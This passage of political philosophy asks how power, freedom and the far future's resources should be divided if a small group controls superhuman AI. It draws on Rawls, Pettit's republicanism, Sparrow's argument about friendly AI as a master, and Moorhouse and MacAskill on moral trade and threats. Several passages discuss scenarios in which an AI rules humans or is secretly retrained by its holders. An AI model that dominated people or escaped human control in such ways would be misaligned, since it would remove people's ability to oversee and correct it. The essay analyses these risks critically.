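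Political power is partly scarce. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. They conclude that everyone should keep a fair degree of control over their own life and surroundings. AI need not make this control scarcer, since one person's freedom to choose a job or a religion usually takes little from anyone else. But power over common decisions, such as whether to build a second superintelligence, is scarce because eight billion people cannot each have the deciding vote.

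Control over the direction of the far future may be the most valuable thing that stays scarce. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could eventually reach between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> stars, if no other civilisation is in the way. An equal division among the people now alive would give each person at least 125 million stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned in 2025 of a race to grab resources beyond Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, and its signatories agreed that countries should use space for the benefit of all, but it has no rule for dividing what anyone extracts there.

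Equal shares of the stars would satisfy anyone whose wishes are modest. A historian could rebuild medieval Baghdad on one of her planets without anyone objecting. But some aims have no natural limit. Someone who wants to create as many happy minds as possible could use every star, and someone who wants to leave the universe untouched would also need them all. Dividing the stars would give each of them part of what they want. It would not settle the case of a man who wanted to fill his share with creatures in pain, because others would object however many stars they owned. Epsilon-magnanimity does not cover such a wish either, because people's objections to it don't depend on the resources it would use.

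Rawls, following David Hume, thought that justice has a role only when goods are moderately scarce and nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else. A holder of superhuman AI might argue that he has ended both conditions, so justice no longer applies to him. But people will still have conflicting claims to whatever stays scarce, and it would be strange if the holder escaped his duties by becoming too strong for anyone to enforce them. Rawls himself denies that the power to threaten people gives anyone a claim.

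Rawls illustrates this with two neighbours, Matthew and Luke, who must divide up the evenings on which each can play music. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke, a pianist, would prefer silence. An earlier philosopher had concluded that Matthew should get 26 evenings and Luke 17, because Matthew can threaten to play regardless. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong here. A principle that gave the people who control the AI more because they could do more damage would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

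### Who has a share

The example assumed that only living people count. Parfit points out that telic egalitarians have no obvious reason to count only the living. If it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, it should also be bad that Inca peasants were worse off than people today. Nobody can help the Incas now, but the same reasoning applies to people not yet born. The Priority View also counts people whenever they live, and in this case it favours the present poor, because later generations will probably be much better off if AI goes well.

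Rawls's veil also hides which generation people belong to. But he assumes that the people behind it all live at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for their successors without losing anything themselves. To prevent this, he suggests assuming that they care about their descendants, or requiring them to choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. A generation that divided all the reachable stars among its members would break the latter requirement, since no later generation could want its ancestors to have done so.

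If the holders can affect how many people will exist, maximizing total welfare and maximizing average welfare are no longer the same goal. Eight billion people with a welfare of 10 each have a total of 80 billion. A trillion people with a welfare of 0.1 each have a total of 100 billion, so someone who wants the greatest total should prefer the larger population, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Rawls concludes that people behind the veil would prefer maximizing the average. But adding a happy person lowers the average if everyone else is happier still, and that seems a poor reason to regret her birth.

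Rawls designed his theory for beings who have an idea of their own good and are capable of a sense of justice, so it does not cover animals. In 1971 he set aside their treatment as an important question he could not answer. Prioritarians have the opposite difficulty, because if a caged hen's welfare counts on the same scale as a person's, the hen may be so much worse off than any human that she should come first. People would have to do less under a sufficiency principle, because giving a hen enough probably costs very little.

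Abundance makes this disagreement less pressing. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people who like cheap meat, and only a little about animals. In a poor country, he allows factory farming. As the country gets richer, he eventually discourages it, and in a rich enough country, even the slightest concern for animals would be enough to make him do so. Good substitutes for meat could remove the conflict altogether. Animals would still have no protection from a planner who cared nothing for them.

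AI systems might also have claims, if some of them come to have experiences. Bostrom and colleagues note that developers create large numbers of artificial agents during training, and that nobody knows how sophisticated such an agent must be before it can suffer. It might have no face or voice to show distress. It might also differ so much from people that treatment cruel to a human would not harm it, and some systems might have no interest in being free. Even someone who is sure that AI systems deserve a fair share would therefore find it hard to know what that share should contain.

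A rule of equal shares could also leave humans with very little if there were many digital minds. If a trillion of them each had the same claim as a person, the eight billion humans would together receive less than 1% of everything. Owners could also copy their digital minds to get a larger share or more votes. Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies, including requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money for it to live well without further help. For elections, they mention dividing the creator's vote between the creator and the new mind, so that a family could not gain influence by multiplying. The thousandth copy would then have almost no vote, even if it closely resembled a human being.

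## The view that good treatment is not enough without a say

If the small group controlling superhuman AI shared the benefits fairly but could stop whenever it liked, everyone else could still object that they depended on its goodwill. Some philosophers hold that people in that position are not free, however well they live, and that they have a right to a say in how the group uses its power.

### The slave of a kind master

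The ancient Romans considered a slave unfree because he depended on his master's will, no matter how much latitude his master gave him. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of freedom, usually called republicanism, on this idea. In his theory, a person is free when nobody dominates them. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it.

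The main rival is the view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, compared a person's options to doors, all of which must be open, including those she doesn't want to go through. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them at his own discretion, because then she would get through only if he let her.

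In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts as interference both force and attaching a penalty to an option, as well as deceiving or manipulating someone about it. Holders whose AI could quietly change what people believed would therefore dominate those people, even if the AI had no control over their money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives examples that favour Pettit's theory. A slave who learns to read his master's moods can please him and suffer less interference. If freedom is only the absence of interference, the slave becomes freer as he gets better at this. By the same definition, a colony whose imperial rulers mostly ignore it would become less free after independence if its new government passed more laws than the old one. Most people would rather say that the slave is better off but no freer, and that the colony has gained freedom.

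Interference still matters in its own right. Few people would want to live in a community that regulated every detail of their lives, even if its rules were public and nobody could bend them. Non-domination also does not require equal wealth. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. The test concerns basic liberties that everyone can exercise at once, such as speech, religion and the choice of a job, so a rich man's yacht does not threaten his neighbours' freedom. Under option B in the earlier example, the builders could have twenty times as much as the poorest half and everyone could still be free, provided the extra wealth bought the builders no power over anyone else. That would be hard to arrange.

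### Pets with kind owners

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever took control, people would survive at their sufferance, and with luck might become their pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even the lucky outcome would be a disaster. By a friendly AI he means one that cares about human welfare. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

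1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
3. A friendly superhuman AI could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. So they should not want a friendly superhuman AI to exist.

The second premise comes from republican theory, in which interference is arbitrary if the people who suffer it have no control over it, even if it is neither random nor cruel. A dog with a kind owner may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

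Sparrow spends the most time defending the third premise. A friendly AI that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator. Even if it asked people what they wanted and carried out their wishes, Sparrow argues, they would not be free, because power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify what they do, and citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop them, if necessary by overthrowing them, but nobody could overthrow a superhuman AI.

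The remaining option is to build an AI that never wants to harm people. Sparrow thinks people would still be at its mercy as long as it could harm them if it ever wanted to. To avoid this, the AI would have to be incapable of wanting to harm them, and he doubts that such a thing would be an agent or that anybody could build it. Luck answers the first doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

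Even if every premise is true, losing freedom may not be the worst outcome. People who would otherwise die might reasonably choose to be pets, and Sparrow accepts that there may be circumstances in which they should. He identifies a drawback of friendly AI that its supporters tend to overlook, but other benefits could outweigh it.

### When the masters are people

If the AI obeys its holders, people are subject to the holders' will rather than the AI's. This makes Sparrow's third premise easier to defend, because it no longer matters whether a machine could be incapable of wanting to do harm. Human holders certainly could want to. They may also change their minds, fall ill, quarrel or hand over control to their children.

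A group can dominate people even if none of its members could do so alone. In Pettit's example, lifeguards who follow a common plan would dominate everyone on the beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A committee that directs a superhuman AI would have much wider powers, and any member whom the others could outvote and expel would be subject to those powers too.

People ruled by other humans also have a complaint that they would not have against a machine. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real evil is subordination, or ranking below another person. As Pettit explains, Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be subordinate or superior to one another, so a superhuman AI that ruled by itself could not make anyone inferior in his sense. If nine people gave the AI its orders, everyone else could rank below each of them. Pettit thinks domination and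 subordination are separate complaints, and people living under the nine could make both.

Until now, human masters have needed the people they ruled. David Hume observed that force is always on the side of the governed, because they outnumber their rulers, and that even a despot depends on the opinion of his soldiers. Slave owners needed labour, and kings needed taxes. With an obedient AI to do the work and the fighting, the holders would not need people for any of this, so the ultimate check that Sparrow describes would fail against human rulers as well. But unlike a superhuman AI, the holders exist before they have this power, and for now a court can still fine or imprison them.

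### A share in the decision

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should share in making it. Taken literally, this is too broad. Nozick pointed out that when four men propose to the same woman, her answer may change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Defenders can reply that the principle excludes decisions that are one person's own business, such as whom to marry. How to use a superhuman AI is not its holders' own business in this sense, because they would be deciding what kind of world other people live in. It is also unusually easy to identify who is affected, at least among the living, because everyone is.

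There are two reasons to give people a say, and superhuman AI weakens the first, which is that more people make better decisions. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how this can happen. If 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. People also know things about their own lives that rulers don't, and rulers who face an election have a reason to listen. But an AI that was right 99.9% of the time would do better alone than the 101 voters. It could learn about people's lives by asking them, and if the people controlling it already cared about everyone, they would not need an election to make them listen.

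The other reason is that people have a right to share in common decisions as equals, even if this does not improve the result. If a forty-year-old man's mother still picks his jobs and girlfriends, he can object that these decisions are not hers to make, even if her choices turn out better for him than his own would. If the holders make everyone's common decisions, everybody else can object in much the same way, however clever the AI is. Consulting the public, as some AI companies have tried, does not answer this objection if the company is free to ignore what people say.

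Pettit relies mainly on equal standing. He doubts that elections reliably find the best candidates, and values them more for reminding people of their power and giving them a stake in free speech. Every law disappoints somebody, so he suggests a "tough-luck test": the losers should have reason to think they were merely unlucky, rather than that the law came from a will hostile or indifferent to their interests. They have that reason if everyone has an equal share of control over those who make the laws. Under the holders' rule, a disappointed person would not have it, even if the decision had been fair.

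One vote among eight billion gives a person hardly any control, and a majority could use its votes to oppress a minority. Pettit therefore wants the constitution to entrench basic liberties, and people to be able to challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. A determined person with a good case can sometimes win in court even after losing every election.

### Legitimacy as distinct from benefit

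If a stranger broke into your house every night and tidied it, you would benefit, but he would have no right to be there. Legitimacy is the right to exercise power, and a group can lack it even when it produces excellent results.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, who writes about AI and political power, separates three questions that anyone with power over others must answer: what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to have it. Generous people in control of superhuman AI could do well on the first question, and fairly well on the second if they followed consistent public rules and heard appeals. But they would have no good answer to the third if they held power only because their company built the technology first.

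Lazar also argues that ordinary, reasonably competent people must be able to tell whether those in power are using that power legitimately. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the part computers play in them. Anyone who governed on the advice of a superhuman AI would find this hard, because the AI's real reasons might be too complicated for anybody to follow. CEV's claim to keep humanity in charge faces the same difficulty.

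### A giant who means no harm

The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is far stronger and cleverer than anyone else in his community. He could easily take it over, but he hates the idea of ruling and prefers to live by himself. On Pettit's theory, the giant seems to make everyone else less free just by being there, which Kramer finds hard to believe. The philosopher Ian Carter agrees with Kramer that freedom depends on how probable interference is.

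Carter's view of freedom can explain much of what is wrong with slavery. A kind master would probably interfere if his slave stopped being deferential, so the slave is less free than he looks. But according to *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020), Carter treats the link between domination and likely interference as empirical, so in principle a good enough master would be no threat to freedom. If a kind group controlling superhuman AI had a 1% chance of ever oppressing people and a quarrelsome democracy had a 5% chance, Carter would have to say that people's freedom was safer with the group.

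Pettit replies that people have two separate reasons to worry. One is the chance of interference, which matters less as it gets smaller. The other is that somebody already has power over them, which remains true however unlikely he is to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that republicans therefore want to reduce a master's power, not merely improve his character.

The giant is a persuasive example partly because he keeps to himself, so nobody has to consider his wishes when planning their day. If the holders ran the economy and the police, people would constantly have to guess what they wanted. Kramer also stipulates that the giant is gentle, whereas the holders' character would be uncertain, and their successors' even more so. A small risk with each new group of holders would add up over time, so even someone who cares only about probability has good reason to want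 limits on the holders' power.

Goldwater offers a different defence of freedom as non-interference. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner all day, even if he never touches it. In the same way, he argues, being a slave already involves actual interference, whatever the master's mood. If he is right, those who reject Pettit's theory can still object to the holders, provided that the holders' control interferes with people as a wall does. It probably would if nobody could travel, publish or open a business unless the holders' AI allowed it. On this view, the giant would leave everyone free, because he has built no walls.

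### Whether domination is everywhere

Kolodny and Thomas Simpson argue that Pettit's kind of freedom is impossible. If enough neighbours joined together, they could overpower anyone. So if domination only requires that others could interfere, everybody is always dominated.

Pettit answers that a group that might form is different from an agent that already has power. He imagines someone who walks into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the newcomer if each of them knows that the others would support taunting him or ordering him out. If they don't know this, there is only a danger that they will come to dominate him. On this account the holders would still dominate others, because they would already be organised and would know what their AI could do. The account has the odd result that a company would dominate nobody until it noticed that its AI could defeat an army, but a company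 that tested its AI carefully would soon notice.

A simpler version of the objection is that somebody must have final authority, and today it is the state. Pettit thinks a state need not dominate its citizens if they share control of it equally. No real state has fully achieved this, but domination comes in degrees. People who accept a little domination from a government they can vote out need not accept far more from a group that controls superhuman AI and that they can't remove.

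### Whether domination is sometimes right

Luck points out that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason to hope that God does not exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests the first. In his example, humanity grows decadent with the help of a friendly AI and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. He argues that it would be better if the AI could stop this, so people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to stop them for the right reasons.

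This is a fair point about atrocities but a poor defence of the holders. They are as likely to become decadent as anyone else, and they would be the ones giving the order to attack. Luck is not confident that even a friendly AI would be the right sort of ruler. He also compares such a ruler to parents, who dominate their children and arguably should. But children grow up, and the law limits what parents may do in the meantime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that children gained when the law gave them rights, because their parents then had less arbitrary power.

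### Whether people could agree to it

Some people might be happy with such an arrangement. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be "the family pet". If everyone agreed to let the holders rule, it is not obvious who could complain.

Consent can make another person's power harmless, as one of Pettit's examples shows. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can then frustrate her wishes for an evening, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the keys back the next day. He would dominate her if he could keep the keys forever or decide to lock up her food as well. Similarly, John Stuart Mill thought that a contract to become a slave should have no force, because the person who signs it gives up the freedom that justified letting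 him choose.

To be like Andrea, people would have to be able to withdraw their consent and get their power back, but holders who needed nothing from them could refuse to return it. The consent would also have to be free, and it would not be if people had lost their jobs and the holders controlled the food supply, or if the AI had talked them into it. Even free consent would not bind those who had said no, or anyone born later.

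### What would take the power away

Someone who accepts Pettit's theory can still hope to limit the holders' power so that it no longer dominates anyone. Most familiar ways of limiting power assume that rulers depend on the people they rule, and would need something to replace that dependence.

Constitutional limits are the usual republican remedy. Pettit wants the rule of law, checks and balances, and entrenched rights to restrain a government, and he wants citizens to be able to challenge its decisions and replace its members. But courts have no army, so they depend on officials and soldiers to carry out their orders and sometimes to refuse the government's orders. If AI took over those jobs, it would have to refuse illegal orders even from the people who control it, and it would have to be impossible for any of them to retrain it in secret. Outsiders would need some way to verify both.

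An AI like this could also make its constitution permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disagreement among republicans about what makes power arbitrary. Some think power is not arbitrary if effective, publicly known rules control it, and an AI that enforced a fixed constitution might meet that standard. Others think the people affected must control the power themselves, so they must be able to amend the rules. But then somebody must count the votes and tell the AI which amendments are valid, and that person could take over everything by lying to it.

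Another remedy is to divide the keys, so that the AI takes no major action unless several people agree. If each of five keyholders had a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the AI, and their choices were independent, the chance that all five would want to abuse it would be 1 in 100,000. But the choices of five directors who work at one company, own the same shares and spend time together are not independent. Five people who can do whatever they agree on also dominate everyone else, just as one person would. Dividing the keys makes outsiders freer only if the outsiders choose some of the keyholders and can replace them. The outsiders would also have to prevent the other keyholders from copying the AI and running it without any keys.

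A right to leave protects workers because an employer who treats them badly will lose them. Kolodny also thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable when people can easily escape them. But holders who needed no workers, customers or taxpayers would lose nothing if people left, and people might have nowhere to go. To live independently, people would need territory that the holders could not enter at will, with enough land, energy and computing power to support themselves. Some republicans favour an unconditional basic income, so that nobody has to submit to an employer or a charity in order to eat. If the holders paid for it, people could leave an employer or a charity but would still depend on the holders.

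## The view that power must stay divided so that people can bargain

Even if nobody minded being dominated, there would still be a reason not to let a small group keep all the power. People who want different things can often each get most of what they want by bargaining, but only if each has something to bargain with. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill of Forethought made this case in two essays in August 2025. They first ask how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives, and their answer is pessimistic, which makes bargaining look important.

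### A narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) measures futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is 1. A future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is as good as a coin toss between extinction and that best future. The paper calls any future above 0.5 mostly great, and argues that very few of the futures people might reach without aiming for them would qualify.

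They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they like short of harming others. War has stopped, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Such a world might still have missed most of what matters, hard as that is to believe, because it could contain a great wrong that its people don't recognise. Many past societies practised such wrongs, including slavery, and people today disagree about which ones they are living with. An environmentalist would point to vanishing species, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist to extreme inequality.

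The common-sense utopia could have flaws of the same kind. Its citizens might own contented digital minds, which would be a grave wrong if nobody should own anyone. Or they might give digital minds the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. They might also stay in one solar system, which would waste nearly everything if more happy lives are always better. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not say which of these would be mistakes. They think that often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

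A single flaw can do this much damage if the value of the future is the product of several factors. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.021. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has good health, money and friends but also severe depression, which can spoil most of the rest. In their toy model, five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected value of the future is then (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, and even a future better than 99.9% of the others scores only 0.48.

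Much of the pessimism in this model comes from assuming that the factors are independent. They may be correlated, because a wiser society might do better on most moral questions. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6, and the chance of a mostly great future would rise from less than 0.1% to about 13%. Nobody knows how closely they are correlated, but the truth is probably somewhere between these two cases.

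### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't use the toy model. They call a moral view fussy if few futures count as mostly great on it, and easygoing if many do. They then look for a plausible easygoing view.

On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. These views are fussy because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. People would also have to use the galaxies in almost exactly the right way, since the best uses may be far better than the rest. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he would have made that trade, but they suspect that other kinds of mind could have experiences much further above the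 ordinary.

Other views put a ceiling on how much value humanity can add. If the ceiling is low enough, people can get close to it without using every galaxy perfectly, but the result then depends heavily on how bad things are counted. One method totals the good and the bad separately and limits each total. A civilisation spread over billions of galaxies could then score very badly by allowing harm in a tiny fraction of them, because that would still be a great deal of harm.

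The other method is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. This view is easygoing, but it has the strange result that a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of joy would be no better than extinction, and that adding a single happy solar system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the easygoing views are probably wrong.

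### Whether people would converge

Even if very few possible futures are superb, people can reach one if they aim for it and have the means. Very few of the shapes a lump of metal could take will fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Likewise, if everyone who reflected carefully arrived at the right values and acted on them, even a dictator might produce a superb future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the second essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), thought so. If they were right, it would hardly matter that those who control superhuman AI were unrepresentative, as long as they reflected.

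People already agree about a great deal. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many apparent moral disputes are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can agree on them for now. Once everybody has plenty of both, a hedonist may want to redesign people for constant bliss, which would horrify someone who cares about knowledge and friendship. Humanity is still near the start on moral questions, like two walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot and must still be near each other, but after a hundred miles could be anywhere.

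Past moral progress is weak evidence too. People judge history by modern values, so history naturally seems to lead towards them. Some of the agreement also came from pressure. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after years of pressure from the US government. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and striking. Chickens cannot do either, and people could design digital minds that never complain about servitude.

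The theoretical argument covers both the case where there are facts about value that do not depend on what anybody thinks and the case where there are not. If there are such facts, careful people might discover them, but they could be so alien that few would want to act on them. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. If so, people who suspect what they would learn may prefer not to learn it, much as some avoid conversations about how much they should give to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case everyone might know the truth and ignore it.

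If there are no such facts, the right values for a person might be the ones she would hold after reflecting in the way she thinks best. These are likely to be closer to what she already wants, but different people have little reason to reach the same values. Even two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters would also have to agree on which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had, and on what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. They could also disagree about how to reflect, such as how much to trust their first intuitions. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, coherent extrapolated volition would produce far less agreement than its supporters hope.

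This argument casts much more doubt on agreement about details than on agreement about basics. It gives little reason to doubt that thoughtful people would agree to end hunger and torture, and anyone who mainly wants a decent future for everybody may need only that much agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill want more because they think most of the possible value depends on the details.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people should act mostly as though others could come to share their values, rather than seek as much power as they can in case nobody does. Suppose someone with a billionth of the world's power multiplies it a hundredfold. If values don't converge, this improves the future by about a millionth of what it would be worth if she controlled everything. But if very different beings do tend to converge, the future is worth far more, and she could probably do more good by making it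 slightly safer or wiser.

This is a good answer for almost everybody, but not for someone about to control superhuman AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for people who can enormously multiply their own power, and such a person could multiply his by a billion. They say there are probably other arguments against seeking power, and they would need those arguments to persuade him.

### How moral trade works

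Moorhouse and MacAskill put most of their hope in moral trade, an exchange between people with different moral views that leaves each better off by their own view. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob could agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both would think the world had improved. Trade could help even if very few people had the right values, and they consider cases where the fraction is as low as one in a million.

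Suppose environmentalists and utilitarians have equal power and must divide the universe into a near region, which includes Earth, and a far region. The environmentalists want to protect nature on and around Earth, so they value the near region at 0.9 and the far region at 0.1. The utilitarians want to create as many happy lives as possible and need room for them, so they value the near region at 0.1 and the far region at 0.9.

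| Arrangement | Value to environmentalists | Value to utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Each group takes half of each region | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each group takes the region it prefers | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The environmentalists have all the power and keep both regions | 1 | 0 |

If the two groups split each region equally, each gets half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, which is 0.5. If they trade, each gets 0.9. But if the environmentalists start with all the power, they can keep both regions. They would lose only 0.1 by giving up the far region, and the utilitarians would gain 0.9. The utilitarians have nothing to offer in return, though, so they could get the region only as a gift.

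Even a small stake changes this a great deal. Suppose the environmentalists hold 90% of each region and the utilitarians 10%, so that they start with 0.9 and 0.1. The utilitarians can offer their tenth of the near region, which is worth 0.09 to the environmentalists, the same as the environmentalists' own share of the far region. At best, the utilitarians could trade it for the rest of the far region and end up with 0.9. If the environmentalists drove the hardest possible bargain, the utilitarians would stay at 0.1. Trade can help even when power is unequal, but the stronger side may capture nearly all of the gain.

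The example assumes that the environmentalists hardly mind what happens far away, which is not true of those who want the whole universe left untouched. But people differ in many other ways that make trade possible. For instance, some are more willing than others to wait for results or to accept risk. Two groups can also share the same resources if they find what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

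Superhuman AI could make such deals easier by drafting contracts that nobody can break and by searching for bargains people would never have thought of. But abundance might make trade harder. People with modest wishes lose little by giving up distant galaxies, but once they have satisfied those wishes, they may turn to aims with no natural limit. In a summary of the argument, Will MacAskill imagines people who collect galaxies like stamps. If both groups in the example wanted as much of everything as possible, neither could gain without the other losing, unless they found a hybrid good.

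Groups whose values seem similar can therefore have less to trade than groups whose values seem very different. If Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but worship different gods, neither has much to offer the other. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

### Goods that many people value a little

Trade can also help people who are mostly selfish but care slightly about the same things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the economist's idea of a public good to things that many people value for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may prefer to spend money on themselves, even though everyone would be better off if they all paid for the shared goal instead.

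Suppose a thousand people each have a dollar. Each gets 1 unit of value from spending it on themselves, and 0.01 units from every dollar anybody spends on ending factory farming. Nobody would give a dollar alone, because they would get only 0.01 units from it. But if all thousand agree to give, each gets 10 units. A single ruler with the same preferences and all thousand dollars would have no reason to give anything, since he would still get a hundred times as much value from each dollar by spending it on himself. He might give once he ran out of things to buy, but until then a thousand slightly moral people who can make agreements would do more good than one of them with all the money.

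### What stops people from trading

Concentrated power is the most obvious obstacle, because when only a few people hold power, fewer moral views are represented in the bargaining and the right one is less likely to be among them. Majority rule can also block trade. If 60% of voters were environmentalists and banned settlement of the far region, the utilitarians could not use it even if nobody else wanted it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to most rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly. They worry that a future majority might ban the best things in life because those things seem unnatural.

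### Why threats could be worse than no trade

The tools that let groups trade also let them threaten each other. In the example above, suppose that each group holds half of each region and they have not yet traded. The utilitarians threaten to poison their half of the near region unless the environmentalists hand over everything they own. The environmentalists would rate the poisoned half at −1, so if they refuse and the utilitarians carry out the threat, the environmentalists end up with 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is worse than an empty universe. The utilitarians lose only the 0.05 that their half of the near region was worth to them.

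The environmentalists would do better to give in and get 0. In effect, the threat gives the utilitarians all the power. If the environmentalists refuse anyway, perhaps to discourage future threats, both groups end up with less than the 0.5 they would have had if deals had been impossible. An ordinary bargainer might not carry out a threat that left him worse off, but an AI that can make promises unbreakable could do the same for threats.

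In a footnote to the collected essays *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) shows how carrying out threats could make the future worse than nothing, even if it used only a small share of resources. Suppose that people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If bad things count as much as good things, the total value falls from 100 to 99 − 1 = 98. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it falls to 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than if nothing had existed. Many people give suffering extra weight, though MacAskill's estimate elsewhere in the collection is that bad things count only four to ten times as much as good things.

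Decent people may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. The cruel minority in Cederborg's random-draw example gained influence in much the same way.

One remedy is to ban threats, as legal systems already do when they punish blackmail or refuse to enforce some contracts made under duress. But it is hard to define what counts as a threat. Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her. With superhuman AI, he could perhaps change himself so that he really would suffer terribly if she refused. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all sides would accept a law against such threats, or that it would last. They say they have not looked deeply into the problem, and that other researchers publish little about it because learning about threats can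 make people more likely to use them.

MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. The case for convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%, a modest improvement. He warns that the argument leaves aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale.

### People with nothing to offer

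Bargaining favours people who are already powerful. The result of any deal depends on what each side would have without one, so a group that starts with 90% of everything can hold out for longer than a group that starts with 10%. Rawls made the same complaint about a deal that gives a trumpeter more evenings to play than a pianist because the trumpeter can ruin the pianist's evenings. Many of those who most need protection, including infants, animals and people not yet born, cannot bargain at all.

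Ordinary adults might join them once rulers no longer need their work, taxes or obedience as soldiers. *These Parchment Barriers*, the first post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, describes the modern state as the product of a long bargain between owners of wealth, holders of political power and the people. It warns that the people may have little or no place in future negotiations.

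Moorhouse and MacAskill can reply that others may bargain for those who cannot. Even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority who care a lot could trade for their better treatment, provided it took few resources. This helps only those whose supporters have something to trade. Giving everyone a secure stake before the bargaining starts, such as an equal share of the far region, would be more reliable. But that requires a principle of distribution, which bargaining cannot supply, and it is hard to see why a group that already had everything would agree to it.

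MacAskill acknowledges that his essays do not discuss whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. He argues that power should be divided because this leads to better results. Someone who thinks people have a right to an equal share therefore needs other arguments, such as those based on shared knowledge or the luck of birth.

### Races and war

If several groups have superhuman AI, they may skip safety tests to get ahead, or fight. For this reason, Soares would rather have one careful project than many rivals. Long peaceful competition could also favour the wrong people. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) considers whether good values are inherently disadvantaged against "locust-like" ones. Suppose two groups start out with equal holdings. One reinvests everything and doubles its holdings every decade, while the other also spends on living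 well and increases its holdings by half. After two centuries, the first will own more than 99% of their combined holdings, and the second will have very little to bargain with.

One reply is that the prospect of a monopoly gives rivals a reason to race. If the winner takes both regions in the earlier example, winning is worth 1 and losing 0. A group that agrees to trade gets 0.9 for certain, so it should race only if it is more than 90% sure of winning. Two rivals who judge their chances accurately cannot both be that sure. But rivals are often overconfident, and each would need to trust the other to keep the agreement.

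People can also divide control without building separate AIs. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. The members would have no reason to race one another, and each could bargain over what the AI does. The coalition might still race against countries outside it, and its members might quarrel. It also would not stop a locust-like group from growing faster unless the members agreed to limit how fast anyone could expand.

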